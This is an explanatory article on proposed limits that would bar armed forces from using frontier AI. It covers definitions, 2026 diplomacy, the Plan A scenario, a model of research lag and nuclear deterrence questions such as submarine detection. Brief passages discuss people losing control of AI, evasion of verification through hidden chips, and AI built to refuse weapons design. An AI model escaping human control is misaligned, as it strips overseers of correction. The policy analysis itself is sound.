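# Capability limits on military AI that keep defence research behind civilian science: reasons, definition and verification

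## What a capability limit on military AI would be

A capability limit on military AI is a rule that would bar armed forces and weapons laboratories from using AI systems above a set level of ability, while civilians, including scientists, could still use the most capable systems. Its purpose is to keep weapons research well behind science in general. As of December 2026, no treaty contains such a rule, and none of the main diplomatic efforts on military AI would create one. Anyone assessing the idea has to piece it together from proposals for wider AI agreements, the history of arms control, and research on how states could check each other's computers.

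Suppose a civilian laboratory and a missile laboratory both study ceramics that can survive extreme heat, the first to make better turbine blades for power stations and the second to design nose cones. Under a capability limit, the civilian laboratory may use this year's best model for any of its work, including searching the literature, proposing compounds, writing simulation code and planning experiments. The missile laboratory may use any model below the permitted level, along with ordinary software and human expertise. Its designers may read whatever the civilian team publishes, but they may not use the better model on their own problem, even if the chemistry is the same.

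The *capability ceiling* is the level of AI capability above which the rule forbids military use. It could be fixed, or it could rise while staying some distance behind the *civilian frontier*, the most capable AI that civilian users and scientists may use at a given time. *Defence research* means research and development meant to produce weapons, military equipment or methods of fighting, so the rule covers a private contractor's missile laboratory as well as a ministry's. A *spillover* is a civilian discovery that weapons designers can use without exceeding the ceiling, such as the one in the published ceramics paper. The *lag* is how far defence research trails civilian science, measured in years of progress at the pace before AI. Suppose the two start level, and over five years AI lets civilian materials science make progress that would once have taken twenty years, while missile research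 makes progress that would have taken eight. The lag is then twelve years.

Much of what armed forces have called AI would stay legal under a capability limit. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) uses "AI" in its 2026 yearbook as a catch-all for techniques that let computers and robots solve problems that once required human thought. Military AI in that sense is decades old. The Belfer Center (2025) at Harvard lists among its early examples a US program of the late 1980s that planned the transport of personnel and supplies. A capability limit would instead apply to general systems that can do a large part of a researcher's work. OpenAI draws a similar line in a paper on international security, where it separates frontier systems that plan, reason and coordinate from narrow applications such as image recognition or the last phase of targeting. It adds that the boundary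 is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. This makes a limit harder to apply, because a target-recognition program that may be far below the limit today may be succeeded by a general model that exceeds it and has thousands of other uses.

### Terms from computing and arms control

A limit could apply to making an AI model or to using it. In *training*, a developer makes the model by running vast amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the outputs. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both use *compute*, or processing power, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or chips. Training compute also serves as a rough stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure.

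The missile laboratory mainly needs inference, since it does not have to train a model if it can get access to one that somebody else has trained. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can refuse a customer. However, anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it on private machines, including those on military sites, and the supplier cannot take it back. A ceiling set below the best open-weight model would therefore forbid armed forces to use a model they may already have downloaded, and compliance would depend on inspection or good faith.

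*Dual-use* technology has both civilian and military uses. AI models are a clear example, since the same weights can serve a hospital and an air force without modification. *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General's Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) cites Faculty AI, a British company that has worked with the government on health and education and also develops AI for military drones. France's military AI agency works with Mistral, a French start-up, and Acheson quotes the agency's director on the result: "We no longer have this separation between tech and defense." A capability ceiling would require rebuilding that separation.

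*Verification* is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, for instance by inspecting sites or tracing equipment. It is meant to deter or expose *breakout*, which here means leaving or secretly breaking the agreement and using frontier AI for military purposes. A state that gives up chemical weapons destroys its stocks and has to rebuild them before it can cheat on any scale. Under a capability ceiling, by contrast, the systems forbidden to the armed forces would keep running legally in the country's civilian data centres, and the armed forces might need little more than a login to use them.

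### Rules that resemble it

Bans on particular weapons restrict what a laboratory may build. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under such a treaty, the missile laboratory could not build a missile that targets people on its own, but it could still use the strongest model in the world to design other kinds of missile.

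Requirements for human control apply to the decision to use force, and oblige a commander to approve a strike or be able to call it off. They do not restrict how weapons are invented, so a laboratory could hand its whole design process to AI and still comply, provided an officer gives the order to fire.

Caps on AI training that bind everyone limit the most advanced civilian AI as well as military AI. The turbine researchers lose the better model along with the missile designers, so no gap opens between them. Such caps are easier to verify than a military-only ceiling, because an inspector has to find out only how large or how capable a model is, and not also what its users do with it. A state could accept all of these rules together, and some proposals combine them.

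### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have so far discussed weapons, responsibility and nuclear launch, but not the capability of the underlying AI. Most of the effort has gone into autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, agreed in Geneva to spend two years working out an international instrument on these weapons. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names Israel as a third opponent and reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly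 soon. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop". The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, Anews reports. The group has to sort weapons into those that states can prohibit under the laws of war and those they can only regulate. Even if it fully succeeds in 2028, missile laboratories would therefore still be free to choose their design tools.

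The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, held in La Coruña in February 2026, dealt with conduct. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encouraged clear chains of command, and undertook to share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". This condition lets each state decide how much to reveal, so the commitment falls well short of verification. An American declaration of November 2023 had a similar gap, because it provided for no audit by rivals. According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), Washington pressed states to develop military AI by methods that their own defence establishments could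 audit. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in La Coruña that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because they see reasons for restraint but do not want to be the only ones restrained.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration with much the same commitment (Fortune, 2024). The Lima statement included no means of checking compliance. It also covers only the use of nuclear weapons, so a warhead designer in either country could consult any AI model without contradicting it. Worsening relations since early 2022 have also interrupted communication channels between the five main nuclear powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) account of a series of expert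 roundtables that ended in Geneva in December 2024.

### The nearest proposals

Proposals from outside government go further, and they differ in how much AI capability they would deny to armed forces and how much to everyone else. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since 1915, would set the capability ceiling for armed forces at zero. In its April 2025 submission to the United Nations, written by Acheson, WILPF asks states to stop using AI in the military domain, pass national laws to that effect and pursue a global prohibition. It also asks companies, engineers and scientists to pledge never to contribute to military AI, and banks and pension funds not to finance it.

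WILPF's reasons for a total ban are mostly about the battlefield. Acheson argues that software lacks the compassion and judgement that can restrain a soldier, that it makes unpredictable errors, and that distance from the killing lowers the threshold for war. Acheson also argues that governance will not suffice, given the profits and power at stake. The speed of weapons research plays little part in the argument. Nor does WILPF want civilian AI to advance quickly, since it asks states to cut the number of data centres and the overall use of AI. A total ban would spare negotiators from having to measure capability. But if it defined "AI" as broadly as SIPRI does, it would cover logistics software of the kind the US built in the 1980s, and inspectors would have to look for ordinary programs on ordinary computers.

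Some academic work lies closer to the middle. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on AI that would match human abilities across the board, concludes that traditional arms control is poorly suited to such systems. One alternative it offers is an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian applications, the same distinction that a military-only ceiling depends on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) focuses more on getting AI researchers to work with military leaders and diplomats than on designing a rule. It identifies the coming integration of frontier models into defence applications as a risk to address now.

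The most detailed proposal that includes a capability ceiling is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario that a group of forecasters published in July 2026. Their announcement, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation and not a prediction. Plan A mainly aims to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The forecasters would otherwise expect it in 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips, locate existing chips and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, at the same rate, and the resulting systems are available to everyone in the world. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work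 on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reduces the plan to four principles: buying time, publishing the research, spreading AI widely, and keeping the progress reversible. To keep it reversible, the parties would destroy the computing power added since the deal if the deal collapsed. The authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

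Neither Alexander's outline nor Kokotajlo's principles include a lower capability ceiling for armed forces, but the plan does sort uses by danger. Systems that build robots or chips, or that do research relevant to engineered pandemics, must log their work, while most commercial use stays private. A military-only ceiling would need a similar way to sort uses, based on the purpose of the work.

Plan A treats armed forces mainly as a threat to the deal. Alexander assumes that each side will hide some chips and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. By the project's calculation, such an effort would need more than a decade to produce a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to overpower its rivals with acceptable losses. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo proposes to prevent great-power war by letting other countries catch up with the frontier,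 so that none has to fear suddenly becoming helpless. A military-only ceiling would instead hold every army back. Plan A differs most from such a ceiling at the end of its scenario, around 2040, when people are very sure that the AIs are aligned and an aligned AI is given control of the nuclear missiles, with the power to refuse a launch during a coup. That is hard to reconcile with Biden and Xi's affirmation in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

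Plan A is sympathetic to a general shutdown of frontier development, which it calls Plan S, but expects it to be unstable and hard to win support for, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. A military-only ceiling would fare differently against some of the objections to Plan A that Mowshowitz collects. Critics who think superintelligence is a distant prospect object to the burden of a slowdown, but they would have less to object to if civilian science continued at full speed. The technologist Ramez Naam calls Plan A's restrictions a recipe for authoritarianism. His complaint would still partly apply, because inspectors could hardly confirm that armed forces were staying out of civilian data centres without looking inside them. A military-only ceiling would also leave a gap in protection against the danger Plan A ranks highest, that people lose control of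 AI, because this could begin in a civilian company that the ceiling doesn't cover.

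## How a limit would slow defence research relative to civilian science

A capability ceiling would put a weapons laboratory further behind if the best AI could have sped up more of its work. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) considers how much AI could speed up from inside Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. DeBardeleben expects literature reviews, hypotheses, code, simulation and analysis to take little effort with AI, but expects experiments and instrument time to stay scarce, because reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made.

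### What a weapons laboratory would lose

One of DeBardeleben's examples is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment, similar to the missile laboratory's search for ceramics. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise but has instrument time to test only two. A missile laboratory without frontier AI could also test two samples, but it would choose them from a shorter list using cruder simulations, so it would use more of its tests on poor candidates.

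A limit would slow defence research most where a computer can check the answer. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), another Los Alamos paper, gives three examples: designing shaped charges (explosives that focus their force), developing codebreaking algorithms and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. It estimates that six specialists might need a year and about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, a problem on which much encryption rests. AI agents can generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most will be worthless, but at that price even a tiny chance of success per attempt is worth paying for. A capability limit would remove only part of this advantage, since the laboratory could still run a permitted model a million times.

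Other stages take years whichever model the designers use. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who work in laboratories and in the field, covers designers of fuel capsules for experiments on shared laser systems. They get few chances to use the lasers and cannot get a wasted chance back, so they are wary of AI advice that might be wrong.

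Suppose that a new missile takes ten years to develop, with four years of computer work and six of testing, manufacture and field trials. If frontier AI makes the computer work ten times as fast, the missile takes 6.4 years. If a permitted model makes it twice as fast, the missile takes eight. The limit therefore delays the missile by 1.6 years, although the forbidden model does the computer work five times as fast as the permitted one.

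Robots can shorten some physical stages too. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a system called Adam can start up to 1,000 biology experiments in a day and that a mobile robot chemist ran 688 experiments in eight days, whereas a human operator typically manages a few a day. Both machines predate today's large models, so a weapons laboratory could run similar ones without exceeding the ceiling. However, they would help a weapons laboratory less than they help a drug company. DeBardeleben finds automated laboratories most useful where specimens and procedures can be standardised, and less useful where the work depends on large facilities or unique observations, as much of weapons testing does.

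### An illustrative model of the lag

A simple model can show how these effects add up across a field. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its inputs for any country's armed forces. In the model, civilian science runs at *a* times the pre-AI pace, defence research under the ceiling runs at *b* times that same pre-AI pace, and *s* is the share of the extra civilian progress that spills over to weapons designers.

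After *t* years, civilian science has made *at* years of progress at the old pace. Defence research has made *bt* years through its own work and gained another *s*(*a* − *b*)*t* from civilian discoveries. The lag is the difference:

lag = (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*)*t*

If *a* = 10, *b* = 2 and *t* = 5, civilian science advances by 50 years and defence research by 10, so with no spillover the lag is 40 years. If half of the extra progress spills over, defence research gains another 20 years and the lag falls to 20. If nine tenths spills over, it gains another 36 and the lag falls to 4. The table repeats the calculation for slower civilian science, keeping *b* at 2 and *t* at 5.

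| Pace of civilian science (*a*) | Lag with no spillover | Lag with half | Lag with nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 years | 20 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 15 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.5 years |

Weapons research can be fast even when it lags far behind civilian science. In the case with *a* = 10 and half spillover, defence research trails by 20 years but has made 30 years of progress in five. That is six times the old pace, and three times the pace it would have had without the civilian discoveries. A government that worries about how soon its rival will field new weapons should care about that pace at least as much as about the lag.

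The model also simplifies by treating progress as a single quantity, although a field can advance quickly in theory while its tests are delayed because the test ranges are fully booked. It assumes that discoveries spill over immediately, but weapons designers need time to find and adapt them.

### How much AI speeds up research

Microsoft's chief executive has spoken of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, which would make *a* equal to 10. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, contrast that goal with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might slow science down, which would put *a* below 1, if good predictions from wrong theories keep researchers attached to those theories. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements.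 In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it had no confidence in the data behind one apparent measurement, a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI and scientific discovery, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

AI can produce enormous gains on single steps of research. Generous and colleagues calculate that, at the rate of improvement between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. They also cite an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a speed that faster hardware alone would not have achieved until 2045. In materials, AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, about 160 years' worth at researchers' previous rate of about 2,500 a year. Turning one of those compounds into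 a working armour plate would still take much more work.

In a similar case from biology, José Penadés's team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. When Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent, it returned five explanations within two days and ranked the team's own unpublished answer first, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Having this answer at the start would have saved years, but the team would still have needed to do the experiments that proved it.

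Mathematical research can be done entirely on a computer, and a tenfold speed-up already looks plausible there. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results. According to DeBardeleben, the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. DeBardeleben also describes a public table of the largest known networks of a certain type, in which contributors replaced 192 records between the start of 2026 and 7 October. Parts of codebreaking and algorithm design can also be done entirely on a computer.

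AI research needs computers but few physical instruments, so it should be among the next fields to accelerate. DeBardeleben reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday. It was also running a record number of experiments per active experimenter, though extra computing power may explain part of that. These figures measure activity, and results can take much longer to appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers may need a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

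Evidence on the resulting pace is limited and mixed. The American think tank IFP reported in its 2026 study of automated AI research that capability had begun to grow faster in Anthropic's tests. But independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, helps to judge whether a factor of 10 is realistic elsewhere. Under this law, the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies it to research by treating the decisions that need human judgement as the fixed part. If those decisions make up a tenth of the work, AI cannot make the whole more than ten times faster. Even if they make up a twentieth, AI has to do the rest 19 times faster to make the whole ten times faster.

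The recent results in mathematics weaken Liang's assumption that people must supply whatever is new. But the same arithmetic applies to physical work, which Liang treats as a separate delay on top of the human one. If an experimental field spends a third of its time on tests that nobody can speed up, no AI can make the field more than three times as fast.

No single value of *a* fits all of science. About 10 is plausible now for mathematics and algorithms, but 2 or 3 is a safer guess for fields that have to wait for furnaces, animals or test ranges, at least until robots do more of the bench work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also predicts that fields will accelerate at different rates, depending on how well they can remove delays in testing. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026), which compares AI with older computing methods, finds the clearest gains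 in simulation-heavy fields and mixed results in engineering. Much weapons development is engineering, so a ceiling might hold back a missile factory less than it holds back a group that simulates explosions.

### Spillover in sensors and materials

A better superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance, could be discovered in a civilian laboratory and then used by a navy. Most superconductors work only at very low temperatures. One that worked at higher temperatures would improve power grids and medical scanners, so civilian laboratories have good reason to look for it with the best AI available. It would also make superconducting sensors, which can detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, easier to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues describe how such materials could lead to large networks of sensors that could find submarines. At the time of their paper,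 in February 2026, nobody had confirmed an AI-aided breakthrough in these materials.

Under a ceiling, the navy could not ask a frontier model to design the sensor network. But it could read the paper on the new material and buy sensors from a company that makes them for hospitals or mineral surveys. It would still have to filter out ocean noise, build the floating or underwater platforms, and hold sea trials. These jobs would take time, but civilian researchers would already have done the hardest scientific step.

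Materials research gives a wider range of outcomes. A denser battery for electric cars will also keep a drone in the air for longer, with little further science, so *s* is close to 1. The heat-resistant ceramic for turbine blades falls in the middle. If the civilian team publishes its full results, including the compositions that failed, the missile laboratory can start with the best two candidates instead of searching through ten thousand. It still has to run its own tests, because a nose cone heats up faster than a turbine blade and has a different shape. Coatings that hide aircraft from radar are at the other end of the range, because civilian industry has little use for them and publishes less research that would help.

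Publication therefore gives the armed forces exactly the work that a ceiling is meant to deny them. Released software can give them even more. A civilian team could use a frontier model to write a fast program for simulating airflow and then release it. The program might have no general intelligence and fall well below any capability ceiling, yet it would help missile designers in their routine work.

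Secrecy can limit spillover from civilian science to defence research. DeBardeleben notes that American nuclear weapons laboratories hold classified data and technical records that nobody could assemble elsewhere, and that AI could make those records easier to search and use. Civilian scientists cannot do that work even with the best model, because they have no access to the records. A ceiling would prevent the laboratories that do have access from using the best model on them.

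### Fixed and moving ceilings

Under a fixed ceiling, permitted military models stay at the same level while the civilian frontier advances. With no spillover and the paces used above, the lag is 40 years after five years and 80 after ten. If civilian AI improves, *a* rises, and both the lag and the reward for breaking the agreement grow faster.

A moving ceiling would let armed forces use the AI models that civilians were using a set time earlier, say two years. Suppose that civilian science jumps to ten times its old pace and stays there. Defence research runs at twice the old pace for two years, then gets the better models and also speeds up to ten times the old pace. With no spillover, the lag grows to 16 years' worth of research at the old pace and then stays constant.

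Suppose instead that civilian science keeps accelerating, running at two, four, six, eight and ten times the old pace in successive years. Defence research stays at the old pace for two years and then follows the same sequence from the start. After five years, civilian science has made 30 years of progress at the old pace and defence research has made 14. The lag is again 16 years, but it now grows by four years every year. A fixed calendar delay therefore gives a stable lag only if the pace of civilian science is stable.

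Negotiators might prefer a fixed ceiling because they would have to agree on it only once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes fixed limits on the number of operations that developers may use in training, for both civilian and military AI. But such limits would not hold capability constant, since developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power. The proposal would therefore also restrict dangerous AI research. A military-only rule would leave civilian AI research unrestricted, and armed forces could use its published methods to train better models within the same number of operations.

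A moving ceiling keeps the gap between defence research and civilian science from growing ever wider, but it eventually allows armed forces every system that it now forbids. It makes sense as a way to gain time, for example to build defences against a new kind of weapon before anyone can field it, but makes little sense if some level of AI is too dangerous for armed forces to have at all.

### Inventions made with AI

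In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) come to the problem of spillover by asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Promises may not be enough, since a country with overwhelming power could break them with few consequences. They therefore consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make the feared action very difficult or impossible. For example, the United States might build AI that cannot design devastating new weapons, or that reliably refuses to do so.

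Such guarantees would leave a gap, because AI that only helps with ordinary science could still contribute to technologies that a government later turns against its rivals without using the AI again. Patell and Guest conclude that guarantees might have to cover those technologies as well as the AI systems. This would be technically hard and could mean giving up a lot, because it might stop AI from helping with useful research that also has military applications. They see the same problem with proposals to enforce limits through the hardware that runs AI.

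Patell and Guest's argument applies even more strongly to a military-only ceiling, which they do not discuss. Their guarantees would at least restrict what the most powerful AI does. A military-only ceiling deliberately leaves civilian AI unrestricted, so it does nothing to slow the flow of dual-use inventions. Closing that gap by restricting civilian research would defeat the rule's purpose.

Alternatively, states could let the science proceed and limit what armed forces build with it. They could ban a type of weapon, cap its numbers or restrict its testing. Patell and Guest also describe "active shields", weapons with built-in constraints that prevent their use in a first strike, though they regard the idea as speculative. These measures would apply regardless of how the designers got their knowledge.

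How much a ceiling on military AI would slow defence research by itself depends on the field. In the physics of nuclear warheads it could produce a large lag, because the research relies heavily on simulation, the data are secret, and civilians have little reason to study the same questions. Stealth coatings may be similar. In batteries, commercial sensors and codebreaking, a ceiling alone would achieve much less. The civilian product may need only small changes before a soldier can use it, and an intelligence agency can use a published codebreaking method on the day it appears. Even if AI made civilian research ten times faster, the lag in these fields would be short without limits on the weapons or their use.

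A capability limit causes little delay when development consists mostly of building and testing. The missile that needs four years of computer work and six years of testing and production was delayed by only 1.6 years. A strict cap on flight tests could delay that missile for longer, whichever AI model its designers had used.

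## The argument from deterrence and decisive advantage

According to the argument from deterrence, rival governments would be safer if they all slowed their weapons research. Without that gain in safety, a government would have little reason to slow its own. Nuclear-armed states avoid attacking one another largely because each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. AI could speed up military research so much that one state finds a way to destroy or block another's retaliatory forces before the other can adapt. A state that expects this may attack before its rival succeeds, or race to make the breakthrough first. If both sides hold back their weapons research, neither has that reason to attack or race.

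Most authors who defend parts of this argument write about frontier AI as a whole. Pimpale comes close to a military-only limit in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which mentions a treaty that would cap the computing power used for military research. Few authors have examined whether the case for general restraint also supports restraint by armed forces alone.

### Weapons that survive a first strike

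A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani calls this the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. *Strategic stability* means that no nuclear power has good reason to strike first in a crisis, or to build up its forces for fear that a rival will disarm it.

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show the value of a second-strike capability. The country has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation. In such an auction, a poor state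 that cares more about the outcome can outbid a rich one.

A decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power takes more than wealth or better tanks. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale) defines it as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in other ways but cannot stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power grid might give subnuclear dominance without a decisive strategic advantage.

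### The submarine case

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Missile silos have known positions, but a submerged boat may be anywhere in a large area of ocean. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports that the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than Russia or China. China is expanding its undersea military power, and *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026) calls this arguably the most consequential such expansion since the Cold War.

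Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have reached a level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners could have expected when that boat retired, in about 2080. Navies take decades to replace submarines, and Generous and colleagues warn that defence institutions are not prepared to respond at the speed AI may require.

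If a capability ceiling held military research to twice the old pace, undersea sensing in 2040 would reach only the level otherwise expected in 2050. But if half of the extra civilian progress spilled over into military research, it would reach the level otherwise expected in 2090, still after the last boat's retirement.

Ten times is a high figure for a field that depends on sea trials. Better sensors also do not automatically find submarines. A navy that wants to disarm a rival has to detect a faint signal, locate its source, identify that source as a missile submarine and track it. It has to do this for every boat at once, perhaps throughout a long crisis.

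Background noise makes even the first step difficult. Stefanick explains that searching a large area requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a signal is a submarine or noise. More sensitive software misses fewer submarines but raises more false alarms. At a million decisions an hour, a false-alarm rate of one in a hundred thousand would give the navy ten false alarms to investigate every hour. A submarine can also move into water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding it rises with time but never reaches 100 per cent.

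If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of sinking each of ten submarines on patrol, its chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each boat, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and Pimpale notes that a single boat can launch hundreds of warheads. A breakthrough in sensing would make the chances less independent, because a method that found one boat would probably find the others, but the attacker would still have to rely on an untested plan.

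Each signal that a submarine gives off has its own limits:

- **Sound** travels furthest, but modern boats are so quiet that a British and a French submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. A searcher can send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but the submarine can usually hear the pulses from further away and avoid them.
- **Magnetic disturbance** from the steel hull is detectable only at short range. The superconducting sensors that Pruet and colleagues describe would have to be spread across the ocean in great numbers.
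- **Wakes** sometimes disturb the surface enough for radar satellites to see. Stefanick found no available evidence that satellites can reliably track a boat that stays deep and moves slowly.

Pimpale is more optimistic about detection and proposes combining large satellite fleets with underwater drones. The satellites would use radar to look for wakes and lasers to look for submarines within 200 metres of the surface, though the lasers need clear weather. The drones would follow whatever the satellites found.

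Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviews the technologies in this debate and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Sanchez finds that only AI analysis of passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual, so a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to a summary of Sanchez's MIT seminar, quantum sensors do not address what currently limits detection, and satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what now seems plausible.

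A forecast in decades assumes that research continues at roughly its present pace. If AI compressed a century of sensing research into ten years, several decades' worth of the expected progress could arrive by the mid-2030s. But faster research would not make a faint magnetic signal carry further, and it would help navies hide their submarines. Stefanick expects new sensors to protect submarines before they threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than in distant waters. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines in defended seas close to home.

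The submarine case is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon let one state disarm another, but better evidence that navies would adapt too slowly if Sanchez and Stefanick proved wrong.

### Missile defence and command systems

Missile defence can weaken deterrence because an attacker does not have to destroy every enemy weapon if it can shoot down the survivors. Until now, the retaliating side has had the cost advantage. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a state can overwhelm its rival's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the advantage would switch to the defence. A state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, an idea that the United States abandoned after the 1980s because of the cost.

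Pimpale expects prices to fall because much of the cost of aerospace equipment is intellectual work. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by about 50 to 70 per cent, but the $10 million interceptor would still cost at least $3 million. Parts and factory work would also have to become far cheaper to bring its price down to $100,000. Pimpale thinks some parts would become cheaper, such as the star trackers that satellites use to work out their orientation. These can cost over $100,000, although their components may cost only a few thousand.

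A capability ceiling would prevent only some of this. Civilian launch companies could use frontier AI to make rockets and satellites cheaper, and armed forces could buy them. The ceiling would apply to the design of the interceptors and to the military software that coordinates thousands of them.

Fearon doubts that any missile defence could become good enough to rely on. An opponent can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or bombs smuggled into the country before a war. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, partly in response to American work on missile defence. No one can test a complete defence against a real attack by hundreds of missiles, either.

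A cyber attack could instead stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. Fearon points out that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect command systems from outside networks more thoroughly and use printed codes. Pimpale agrees that an outright takeover is unlikely but thinks that AI could find flaws that an attacker could use to delay warnings or make them less trustworthy. A ceiling might not help much against such attacks, because civilian security researchers also use AI to find software flaws, and an armed force could use the ones they publish.

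### Whether a threatened state would strike or race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for when a nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, I is the cost of mounting the strike, and V* is the smallest prize that would justify it. Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 910. If AI raises the chance to 90 per cent, a prize worth about 12 is enough.

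The formula shows why survivable forces matter, but leaders may not know π and may be unwilling to gamble on an estimate. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves its odds of success, because nobody could test the plan and few political gains would be worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

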